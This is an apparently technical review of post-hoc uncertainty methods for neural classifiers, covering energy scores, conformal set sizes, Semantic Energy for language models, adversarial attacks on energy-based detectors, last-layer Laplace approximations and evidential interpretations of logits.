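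Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply each score by

G(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(−βE(x)))

where β is a positive number that controls the sharpness of the curve. G(x) is always positive and is close to −E(x) when the energy is very low. Multiplying the scores by G(x) is equivalent to dividing the cutoff by it, so inputs with low energy get a stricter cutoff and smaller sets. In one example, two CIFAR-100 images had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, but negative energies of 32.49 and 14.08. The network had misclassified the second image and ranked its true class 27th.

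The method keeps the coverage guarantee because it recomputes the cutoff from the adjusted scores. The guarantee would hold for any positive weight fixed in advance, including an energy from shifted logits, so only the sizes of the sets depend on how informative the energy is. Akhavan Attar and colleagues justify using energy with a proposition that it is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is linear in the negative log density. As in Liu and colleagues' work, this density is the one the energy defines.

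The average set sizes below are for APS, which scores a class by adding its softmax probability to those of all the more likely classes.

| Dataset | 90% coverage, plain | 90% coverage, with energy | 99% coverage, plain | 99% coverage, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.17 | 3.16 | 25.8 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.60 | 1.66 | 39.1 | 32.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 7.56 | 7.11 | 46.8 | 40.7 |

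The adjustment made little difference at 90 percent coverage, but at 99 percent it made the sets 11 to 16 percent smaller. It helped more when some classes had fewer training images than others. On a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the average set at 95 percent coverage shrank from 17.2 to 13.3 classes.

The guarantee doesn't extend to OOD inputs, but a large set can still be a warning sign. When Akhavan Attar and colleagues gave scenes from Places365 to a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average APS set at the 90 percent setting grew from 6 to 87 of the 100 classes. With two related scores, the average set grew only from 3.7 to 5.5 and from 3.8 to 5.6. This is probably because an APS score never exceeds 1, so every class enters the set once the adjusted cutoff is above 1. The other two scores keep rising for lower-ranked classes, which limits the size of the set.

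### Semantic Energy for language models

A language model also ends in a linear layer and a softmax, with one logit for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Semantic entropy is a common way to detect unreliable answers. To calculate it, one samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong.

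*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling and grouping used in semantic entropy but scores each group by the logits. It averages the negative logits of the chosen tokens within each answer, then combines these averages across the group. In the terms of Grathwohl and colleagues, this is a joint energy, since it uses only the logit of the chosen token. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separates correct from incorrect answers on Chinese questions (CSQA) and English trivia (TriviaQA). When all answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

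| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all answers with one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The method provides some information where semantic entropy provides none, but an AUROC around 0.6 is still weak. The derivation assumes that the sum of the exponentials is the same at every position in the text. Logits and log probabilities would then differ only by a constant, and the average log probability of the tokens would rank the answers in much the same way. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change that average, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether raw logits add anything. Ma and colleagues use semantic entropy as their only baseline from earlier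 work.

They concede in their conclusion that logits are "not strictly equivalent to energy" and behave like energies only because of initialisation and regularisation. Their reason is that the cross-entropy is invariant to the scale of the logits. The concession is correct, but the cross-entropy is invariant to adding the same constant to every logit, not to scaling them.

### Adversarial images with lower energy than real ones

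Iacopo Masi's group at Sapienza University of Rome found that adversarial examples for ordinary classifiers often have low energy, and so high density under the model. Researchers have often assumed that they lie where the density is low. Grathwohl and colleagues relied on this assumption when they tried to undo attacks by moving an image a few steps towards lower energy before classifying it, which made their jointly trained network more resistant. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) likewise counts adversarial samples among the low-density inputs that should have high energy.

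The cross-entropy for the correct class y is a difference of two energies:

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, is designed to make this difference large. It can raise the joint energy of the correct class, which lowers that class's logit, or lower the marginal energy. Once a wrong class has nearly all the probability, further steps keep raising that class's logit, and the loss has no upper limit. In the toy case, moving A four units in the direction of w_2 − w_1 takes it to (−2.46, 2), which gives class 2 a probability of 0.999 and lowers the energy from −2.10 to −5.93.

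A targeted attack chooses a wrong class t and tries to minimise E(x, t) − E(x), which favours a higher marginal energy E(x). The attack has to lower the large logit of the correct class. Its loss can't go below zero, so once the target has nearly all the probability, raising the target's logit further reduces the loss very little.

*Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) measured the effect for projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack raises the cross-entropy in many small steps while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, here 8 out of 255 brightness levels. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the energies of the attacked images after 40 steps were almost completely below those of real images, and more steps lowered them further.

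In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues extended the analysis to other attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent accuracy. Most of the attacks had the same limit on how much each pixel could change, but Carlini–Wagner limited the overall size of the perturbation.

| Attack | Energy compared with real images |
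|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | Much lower, distributions almost separate |
| PGD that maximises the change in class probabilities | Much lower |
| APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes), untargeted | Lower, with a small overlap |
| APGD, targeted | Higher |
| FAB, which looks for a minimal perturbation | Higher |
| Square, which tries random changes without gradients | About the same |
| Carlini–Wagner | About the same |

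Untargeted PGD reduced the accuracy to zero. The version that maximises the change in probabilities lowered the energy similarly but left about a third of the images correctly classified, so a low energy doesn't always mean that the attack succeeded. The Carlini–Wagner objective compares the logits of two classes directly and doesn't reward a lower marginal energy. Mirza and colleagues found that PGD lowered the average energy to about −50 on each of three ordinary CIFAR-100 networks of different depths.

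*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports that attacks raise the joint energy of the true class. This does not contradict a drop in marginal energy, because an untargeted attack can cause both.

The energy gap also depends on the network. Mirza and colleagues found that, among classifiers trained on adversarial examples, the gap approached zero as resistance to attacks increased. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) again found that different attacks shift the energies of ordinary networks differently, this time on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. They also found that during adversarial training, the energies of real and adversarial images stayed close until the network began to overfit.

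These results mean that an oblivious attacker can evade a detector that accepts low-energy inputs without trying to, because untargeted PGD gives an image lower energy than real images have. Images with the large perturbations that Borji studied also passed an energy detector every time.

Beadini and Masi reversed the rule and flagged images whose energy was too low. Their detector caught 98.2 percent of PGD images on Imagenette, with false alarms on 1.4 percent of real images, and 98.4 percent on CIFAR-10, with 1.6 percent false alarms. It caught 85.5 percent of untargeted APGD images on CIFAR-10. They then defeated it with an adaptive attack, High-Energy PGD, which maximises the cross-entropy plus λ times the energy. Writing the cross-entropy as a difference of energies turns this into

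E(x, y) + (λ − 1) · E(x)

At λ = 1, the marginal energy drops out, and the attack only lowers the logit of the correct class. Beadini and Masi used λ = 1.2, which adds a mild push towards higher energy. The energies of the attacked images then largely overlapped with those of real images, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero, though this took a few more steps than with ordinary PGD. A detector could reject energies that are too high or too low, which would stop ordinary PGD and many targeted attacks, but it would miss High-Energy PGD, Square and Carlini–Wagner because they all produce energies in the normal range.

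## Averaging over the uncertainty of the last layer's weights

The energy score treats the trained weights as fixed. A Bayesian approach treats them as estimates from a finite training set, which other weights might fit almost as well. It averages the softmax output over all the plausible weights, which lowers confidence where their predictions differ. Doing this for the last layer alone takes little compute and no retraining. Confidence stays below 1 even far from the training data, but sometimes only just below. The method also ignores any uncertainty in the embedding.

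### Why confidence grows without limit

In the toy case, confidence approached 1 as the embedding moved outward. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for the inputs of networks built from linear layers, ReLU functions and simple pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, s(x) = Vx + a.

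Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The path crosses only finitely many regions, so from some point on it stays in one. There the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

s_k − s_j = α(V_k − V_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where V_k is the row of V for class k. The first term grows in proportion to α, so one class pulls ahead of all the others and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no region has two identical rows in V.

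Temperature scaling only divides this difference by a constant, so the confidence still tends to 1. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence is high. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

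Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded. They also conclude that processing the softmax output afterwards can't solve the problem, and they retrain the network to have low confidence on noise images. The Bayesian approach can avoid retraining because it uses the curvature of the training loss, which the softmax output doesn't contain.

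### The last-layer Laplace approximation

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) analyse a two-class classifier. It needs only one weight vector w and one logit s = w·z, and the probability of class 1 is σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). This is a softmax over two logits that differ by s.

Weight decay during training has a Bayesian interpretation: it acts as a Gaussian prior that favours small weights. The trained weights ŵ are then the most probable ones given the prior and the data. The Laplace approximation replaces the full distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred at ŵ. Its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at ŵ:

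H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ + λI,  Σ = H⁻¹

Here p_i is the predicted probability for training example i, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The variance is small where the loss rises steeply, because even a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, and larger where the loss is flat, because the data leave the weights uncertain.

For a new embedding z, the logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights and is therefore Gaussian itself, with

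mean m = ŵ·z  and  variance v = zᵀΣz

It remains to average σ(s) over this Gaussian. The integral has no exact formula, but σ(s) is close to Φ(√(π/8)·s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The constant gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula, and converting back to σ gives

p(class 1|z) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

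If v is zero, this is the ordinary output. The denominator is always positive, so the predicted class never changes.

The variance v resembles a squared Mahalanobis distance, since both multiply the embedding by the inverse of a matrix built from training embeddings. But v is measured from the origin instead of a class mean, and each training example is weighted by p_i(1 − p_i). This weight is 0.25 for an example on the class boundary and about 0.01 for one classified with confidence 0.99. If the network is nearly certain of every training example, λI can dominate H. Then v is close to |z|²/λ, which depends only on the length of the embedding, so v contains almost no information about where the training data lie.

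This interpretation models the distribution of labels given the embeddings, but not the distribution of the embeddings themselves. It therefore requires no assumption about the common factor h(z), unlike the Gaussian and energy interpretations.

### A ceiling that can be very high

For an embedding with a single coordinate z, a trained weight of 2 and a weight variance of 0.5, the logit has mean m = 2z and variance v = 0.5z².

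| z | Mean logit m | Variance v | Ordinary confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 0.999999998 | 0.988 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0.989 |

Far out, the mean and the standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to z. Their ratio settles at a constant, and the averaged confidence approaches σ(2/√(0.5π/8)) = 0.989. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general version. As an input moves away to infinity, its limiting confidence is at most

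σ( |ŵ| / √(π·λ_min/8) )

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that the data determine best.

A ceiling of 0.989 is still high for an input that resembles nothing in the training set. The averaged confidence also keeps rising as z grows, so it is higher at z = 4 than at z = 1 even if all the training data lie near z = 1. The variance v alone would distinguish the two inputs, since it is 16 times as large at z = 4.

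More training data can make the ceiling worse by moving it closer to 1. With negligible weight decay, a variance of 0.5 corresponds to about 19 training examples at z = ±1. With 1,900 examples, the variance would be 0.005, and the ceiling would differ from 1 by only about 10⁻²⁰. The extra examples reduce the uncertainty about the weight, and the model carries that certainty over to regions where it has no data.

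Averaging can do better with more than one coordinate, because the we variance can differ between directions. If we add a second coordinate in which the training data barely vary, with a trained weight of 0 and a weight variance of 62, an embedding at (1, 0) keeps its confidence of 0.862, but confidence along the diagonal (t, t) never exceeds 0.60. The method can therefore detect an unfamiliar input if its embedding points in an unfamiliar direction, but not if the embedding is merely too long.

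*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the ceiling with another post-hoc change. It adds to the logits a zero-mean random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The logits' standard deviation then grows faster than their mean, so all classes approach equal probability as the distance goes to infinity. The added variance is negligible near the data. In the one-coordinate example, an extra variance of 0.03z³ lowers the confidence at z = 1 only from 0.862 to 0.861, but the confidence at z = 1,000 is still 0.64. Image pixels can't move that far, so the limit matters little in practice for images.

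### Tests on noise and on real images

In the first paper, Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the idea on networks with more than two classes, for which they had no theorem. They took 2,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied the pixel values by 2,000, which put them far beyond the range of real pixels, and measured the networks' average confidence on these images. They compared the last-layer method with a Laplace approximation for the weights of all layers.

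| Training data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method was by far the most cautious on three datasets. It achieved almost nothing on MNIST, where its AUROC for separating digits from noise was 0.096, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In theory, the method's confidence has an upper limit, but that limit isn't guaranteed to be low enough to be useful.

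The noise results are also partly due to tuning, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior to give high confidence on familiar validation images and low confidence on uniform noise. The improvement was much smaller on real unfamiliar images. Across eight pairs of datasets, the AUROC was 0.006 to 0.028 higher than with ordinary softmax confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, it rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

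Averaging lowered confidence on familiar inputs as well as on noise. In the two-class tests, average confidence on ordinary test images fell from a range of 94.5 to 99.9 percent to a range of 66.7 to 80.7 percent, with two MNIST digits at 79.4 percent. Averaging does not change the predicted classes, and a network that tells two digits apart is normally right far more than 79.4 percent of the time, so the averaged classifier was probably very underconfident.

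### More than two classes

With several classes, each logit has its own mean m_k and variance v_k, and the average of the softmax has no exact formula. One can approximate it by drawing weights at random and averaging the softmax outputs, or by extending the two-class formula and dividing each m_k by √(1 + πv_k/8) before applying softmax. If all the variances are equal for each input, the second method is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, and it preserves the predicted class.

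If the variances differ, adding the same constant to every mean logit can change which class the extended formula ranks first. For example, if two classes have mean logits of 2 and 1.9 and variances of 4 and 0, the formula shrinks the first logit to 1.25 and leaves the second at 1.9, so class 2 gets the higher probability. Subtracting 2 from both means gives shrunken logits of 0 and −0.1, so class 1 gets the higher probability. The approximation alone causes this reversal, since the exact average gives class 1 the higher probability in both cases if the logits vary independently.

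Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid the difficulty by changing the function. The average of exp(s_k) is exactly exp(m_k + v_k/2), which suggests averaging the exponentials first and normalising afterwards. But if all the variances are equal, the factor exp(v/2) then cancels, and the uncertainty disappears from the result. Replacing the exponential with Φ gives

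p_k ≈ Φ(m_k/√(1 + v_k)) / Σ_j Φ(m_j/√(1 + v_j))

Each average here is exact, and the only approximation is averaging before normalising. Mucsányi and colleagues also use σ in place of Φ, with the same correction as in the two-class formula.

On ImageNet with last-layer Laplace, the formula based on Φ had an ECE of 1.14 percent, compared with 1.18 percent from 1,000 random samples. With σ, the ECE was 1.01 percent for the formula and 1.53 percent for sampling. The formulas need no samples and don't seem to lose accuracy. They can also be used to approximate the whole distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which gave the best detection of slightly corrupted images, though with an AUROC of only 0.639.

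This method isn't purely post-hoc, because Mucsányi and colleagues took a network pretrained with softmax and trained it for another 50 epochs with the new function and a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. That loss improved the networks even without any Bayesian treatment, so averaging doesn't account for all of the improvement over softmax.

### Vision-language models

Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. CLIP can classify an image without training on the candidate classes by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions, one per class, and applying softmax to the cosine similarities. CLIP's image and text encoders each end in a linear projection, and Baumann and colleagues treat only these two projections as uncertain.

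The curvature is estimated from 327,000 image–text pairs. The resulting uncertainty in both embeddings gives each cosine an approximate mean and variance. These go into the extended formula, which takes one variance per class. The added computation increases CLIP's running time by less than 5 percent.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary CLIP | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59% | 5.51% | 4.22% |
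| Food-101 | 3.91% | 4.74% | 1.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45% | 1.88% | 0.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31% | 3.07% | 1.92% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 5.20% | 4.80% | 1.78% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.57% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.71% | 2.67% | 2.06% |

Baumann and colleagues chose both the temperature and the main setting of the Laplace method on ImageNet, so the comparison tests how well those choices work on other data. The single temperature made calibration worse on two datasets, while Laplace improved it on all seven. The two methods had almost equal cross-entropy, with Laplace slightly better on four datasets and slightly worse on three. Laplace's advantage in ECE therefore doesn't mean that its probabilities are much better overall.

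The method also works without the original training data, so it can be used on models whose developers keep that data private. When Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature from a different public collection of images and captions, the ECE was still lower than ordinary CLIP's on all seven datasets.

### Is the last layer enough?

All the weights in a network are estimates, and it may seem arbitrary to doubt only those in the last layer. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared this choice with a treatment of the whole network. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights θ̂:

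f(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to either all the weights or only those of the last layer. The approximation is exact for the last layer.

To sample plausible weights, they add random noise to the trained weights and run gradient descent until the linear model again reproduces the network's outputs on the training data. This removes only the noise that affects those outputs, so the resulting models agree on inputs similar to the training data and disagree on others. The uncertainty score is the variance of the largest softmax probability across the models, usually ten.

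The table gives the AUROC of this score for two tasks: separating correct from incorrect predictions, and separating correct predictions from OOD inputs.

| Network and training data | Errors, all layers | Errors, last layer | OOD, all layers | OOD, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.928 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.887 |
| ResNet9, MNIST | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
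| ResNet9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.965 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 |
| ResNet50, house numbers | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the two treatments perform equally well. The table supports this for detecting errors, but for OOD inputs the full treatment had a small advantage on average, and a clear one for LeNet, the oldest and smallest of the networks. The ranking can also change with the score used. With mutual information instead of variance, the last-layer treatment did better on ImageNet, at 0.918 against 0.895.

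The difference in computation is much clearer. On CIFAR-10, the full treatment took 7 minutes 36 seconds and the last-layer treatment took 34 seconds. For GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.842 with all layers and 0.823 with the last layer, but this difference was within the variation between runs. The last-layer version was ten times as fast and used less than a third of the memory. The full treatment also had no consistent advantage on nine regression datasets.

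Their theory concerns randomly initialised networks as the layer widths and the number of training examples grow together. They compare the prior probability that each model assigns to the training targets. The full treatment had an advantage only when the examples greatly outnumbered the coordinates of the embedding. This is common. ImageNet, for example, has about 626 training examples for each coordinate of ResNet50's embedding. In their experiments, however, the advantage disappeared during training, and the last-layer model did better by the end.

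*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) argues that the last layer alone misses uncertainty from earlier layers. Its method adds an estimate of the earlier layers' contribution to the last-layer features, and takes about as much computation as an ordinary Bayesian last layer. Before a further approximation that saves computation, its variance is provably never smaller than the ordinary method's. A larger variance makes the model more cautious, but it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better only if it grows more for the unfamiliar ones.

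Gillis and Trappenberg raise a different objection. They hold that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from training several whole networks independently. These networks can learn different features, and their disagreement shows where the choice of features matters. Wilson and colleagues also describe such ensembles as the strongest performers overall, though training an ensemble for CIFAR-10 took almost 48 hours.

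Both treatments that Wilson and colleagues compared start from one trained network and stay close to it. The two performed equally well, which shows that small changes to the earlier layers add little. This result is weaker support for the paper's broader suggestion that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves, because neither treatment includes networks that have learned different features.

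### Fixed features under attack

The last-layer method assumes that the embedding is correct and that only the weights applied to it are uncertain. An adversarial perturbation violates this assumption because it changes the embedding through the earlier layers, which the method treats as certain.

Wilson and colleagues use "robustness" to describe a property of the kernel, the function that determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together under the model. They call a kernel robust if it makes the training data probable. They expect such a kernel to give adversarial inputs a higher uncertainty, but state that their definition does not concern the robustness of the predictions. By their measure a last-layer kernel can be robust, whereas earlier work that measured the sensitivity of predictions concluded that models with this kernel never are. Wilson and colleagues ran no adversarial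 attacks, and neither did Kristiadi and colleagues in their main experiments, which use noise and unfamiliar images.

Even without such a test, we know from the two-class formula that averaging, like temperature scaling, never changes the predicted class. Accuracy under an oblivious attack is therefore the same with or without averaging, so averaging can protect only by lowering confidence in the wrong label.

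Whether confidence falls depends on which way the attack pushes the embedding. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the weight variance is 0.5 in the first and 62 in the second. An attack could start from an ordinary member of class 2 at (−1, 0).

| Embedding after the attack | Ordinary confidence in class 1 | Averaged confidence in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.97 |
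| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 0.86 |

An oblivious attacker has no reason to avoid changing the second coordinate, because it doesn't affect the logit. If the perturbation moves the embedding to (3, 2), the averaged confidence gives a warning. An adaptive attacker can maximise m/√(1 + πv/8), which is as easy to differentiate as the logit and favours (3, 0) over (3, 2). The ceiling on the averaged confidence doesn't stop the attacker, since a wrong answer only needs as much confidence as ordinary images get. An attacked image with its embedding at (1, 0) is indistinguishable from a typical member of class 1.

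Attacks that give an image an ordinary embedding of the wrong class also defeated OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector. Treating the earlier layers as uncertain too might make such attacks harder, because two images with the same embedding can still differ in J(x). The last-layer and full treatments score nearly equally on unfamiliar images, but those comparisons don't test whether they would also perform equally under attack.

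## Logits as amounts of evidence

The last-layer Laplace approximation estimates how well the training data determine the weights. Other methods keep the trained weights fixed and interpret the logits as amounts of evidence. A class probability of one half can then come from almost no evidence or from a lot of conflicting evidence. One version derives softmax from Dempster–Shafer theory, and another uses the logits to define a distribution over class probabilities. In both, the trained weights don't determine the total amount of evidence.

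### Belief in sets of classes

Dempster–Shafer theory extends probability theory by allowing belief to be assigned to a set of answers without being divided among the set's members. A mass function distributes a total of 1 over the non-empty sets of possible answers. Mass on a set supports the claim that the correct answer is in that set, and mass on the set of all answers represents ignorance.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a dog, a wolf or a cat. The muzzle supports {dog, wolf} with mass 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to {dog, wolf, cat}. The plausibility of an answer is the total mass of the sets that contain it. Dog and wolf therefore have plausibility 1, and cat has 0.4.

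The ears support {cat} with mass 0.5, and the other 0.5 goes to all three animals. Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and giving the product to the intersection of the two sets:

m(A) = (1/(1 − κ)) · Σ_{B∩C=A} m₁(B) m₂(C)

The conflict κ is the sum of the products whose two sets share no member. Here it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, from {dog, wolf} and {cat}. The rule discards this part and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.43 on {dog, wolf}, 0.29 on {cat} and 0.29 on all three. The plausibilities are now 0.71 for dog, 0.71 for wolf and 0.57 for cat. Dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29.

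If a source gives mass r to one set of answers and the rest to the set of all answers, its weight of evidence is −log(1 − r). When two such sources support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies their values of 1 − r, so their weights of evidence add. A logit is also a sum, with one term for each embedding coordinate.

### Softmax as normalised plausibility

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, uses this similarity to reinterpret the last layer. Take a two-class classifier with one logit, s = w·z + b. Split the bias b into constants a_j, one for each coordinate, and write

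e_j = w_j z_j + a_j,  so that  Σ_j e_j = s

If e_j is positive, coordinate j supports class 1 with weight of evidence e_j. If it is negative, the coordinate supports class 2 with weight |e_j|. Let P be the total weight for class 1 and N the total for class 2. Combining all the coordinates by Dempster's rule gives

m({1}) = (1 − exp(−P)) · exp(−N) / (1 − κ)

m({2}) = (1 − exp(−N)) · exp(−P) / (1 − κ)

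m({1, 2}) = exp(−P − N) / (1 − κ)

with κ = (1 − exp(−P))(1 − exp(−N)). The plausibility of class 1 is m({1}) + m({1, 2}), which simplifies to exp(−N)/(1 − κ). For class 2 it is exp(−P)/(1 − κ). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 1/(1 + exp(N − P)), which is the network's ordinary output because P − N = s.

The output depends only on the difference between P and N, whereas the masses also depend on their sum:

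| Evidence for class 1 (P) | Evidence for class 2 (N) | Mass on class 1 | Mass on class 2 | Undecided mass | Softmax probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.88 |

In the first row, no coordinate contains information about the class, while in the second there is strong evidence for both classes. Softmax gives 0.50 in both cases.

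With more than two classes, each coordinate gives a separate piece of evidence about each class k, which supports either k or the set of all the other classes. The normalised plausibilities again equal the softmax probabilities, and some mass can now go to sets such as {1, 2}.

Denœux tried the method on data about heart attacks in 462 South African men, using age and LDL cholesterol as inputs. These inputs give conflicting evidence about a young man with high cholesterol, and little evidence about a man near both cut-off points (about 50 years and a cholesterol level of 6.87). A cautious rule named a class only if its belief (here, the mass on that class alone) was at least the plausibility of the other class. It left 42.2 percent of the men undecided and misclassified 12.0 percent, compared with 31.4 percent when the classifier had to decide every case. The undecided men were split almost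 equally between the two classes. Denœux didn't compare this rule with one that left the same number of men undecided by choosing those with softmax probabilities closest to one half, so the benefit of using the masses is unclear.

### How to divide the evidence

Training determines the bias b but not the constants a_j, which only have to add up to b. For example, suppose the bias is zero and an embedding has z_1 = z_2 = 0. The embedding has no evidence for either class if the constants are (0, 0), as in the first row of the table, but strong conflicting evidence if they are (3, −3), as in the second row. With several classes, one can also add the same vector to every weight vector without changing the softmax probabilities. This is the same shift that makes the energy score arbitrary.

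Denœux chooses among the possibilities by the principle of least commitment, which recommends the mass function that contains the least information. He minimises the sum of the squared weights of evidence over all training examples, coordinates and classes. The solution first subtracts the average weight vector from every weight vector, and likewise for the biases. If w*_jk is the resulting weight of coordinate j for class k, the evidence becomes

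e_jk = w*_jk (z_j − μ_j) + s̄_k / J

where μ_j is the average of coordinate j over the training data, J is the number of coordinates and s̄_k is the average centred logit of class k. A coordinate at its average value therefore contributes only an equal share of the class's average logit. Denœux also points out that weight decay during training roughly serves the same aim, because it keeps the squared weights small.

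The minimisation doesn't use labels. Capellier, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping*, therefore suggest using unlabelled recordings to choose the constants for a network that detects roads in laser scans. They warn that in deep networks the constants may be negligible next to the products w_j z_j, so choosing them well might make little difference. For their own system, they changed the last layer to centre its inputs during training, so the method is no longer post-hoc.

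The derivation also treats the coordinates as independent sources, although the same layers compute all of them from the same image. This assumption affects the result even after least commitment has fixed the constants. Suppose that a two-class network has weight vector (1, −1), no bias, and embeddings that average zero. At z = (3, 3), the first coordinate contributes 3 and the second −3, so the evidence conflicts strongly. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one new coordinate proportional to the sum of the old ones and the other to their difference, without changing the logit for any input. The logit depends only on the difference, which is zero here, so the conflict becomes a complete lack of evidence. Applying ReLU to each coordinate gives a network preferred axes but doesn't make the coordinates independent.

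### A distribution over class probabilities

The second version uses the Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible list π of class probabilities:

p(π) ∝ Π_k π_k^(α_k − 1)

The parameters α_k are positive, and the average probability of class k is α_k/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the parameters. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one half. The first pair makes every probability equally likely, so nothing is known about the class. The second concentrates the distribution near one half, which suits a truly ambiguous input.

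Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, trains a network to output the Dirichlet parameters α_k. *probly* (2026) describes a software library that uses α_k = exp(s_k) + 1 and measures epistemic uncertainty by the vacuity, K/α_0, where K is the number of classes. In Dempster–Shafer theory, one can treat (α_k − 1)/α_0 as the mass on class k and the vacuity as the mass on the set of all classes. The K class masses and the vacuity sum to 1.

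An ordinary network fits this description most closely without the added 1. If α_k = exp(s_k), the average class probabilities equal the softmax probabilities. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) also uses this relation. The total α_0 is then the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which equals exp(−E), where E is the energy. Adding 5 to every logit therefore multiplies the total evidence by about 148 but leaves the average class probabilities unchanged. With the added 1, the same shift changes those probabilities too.

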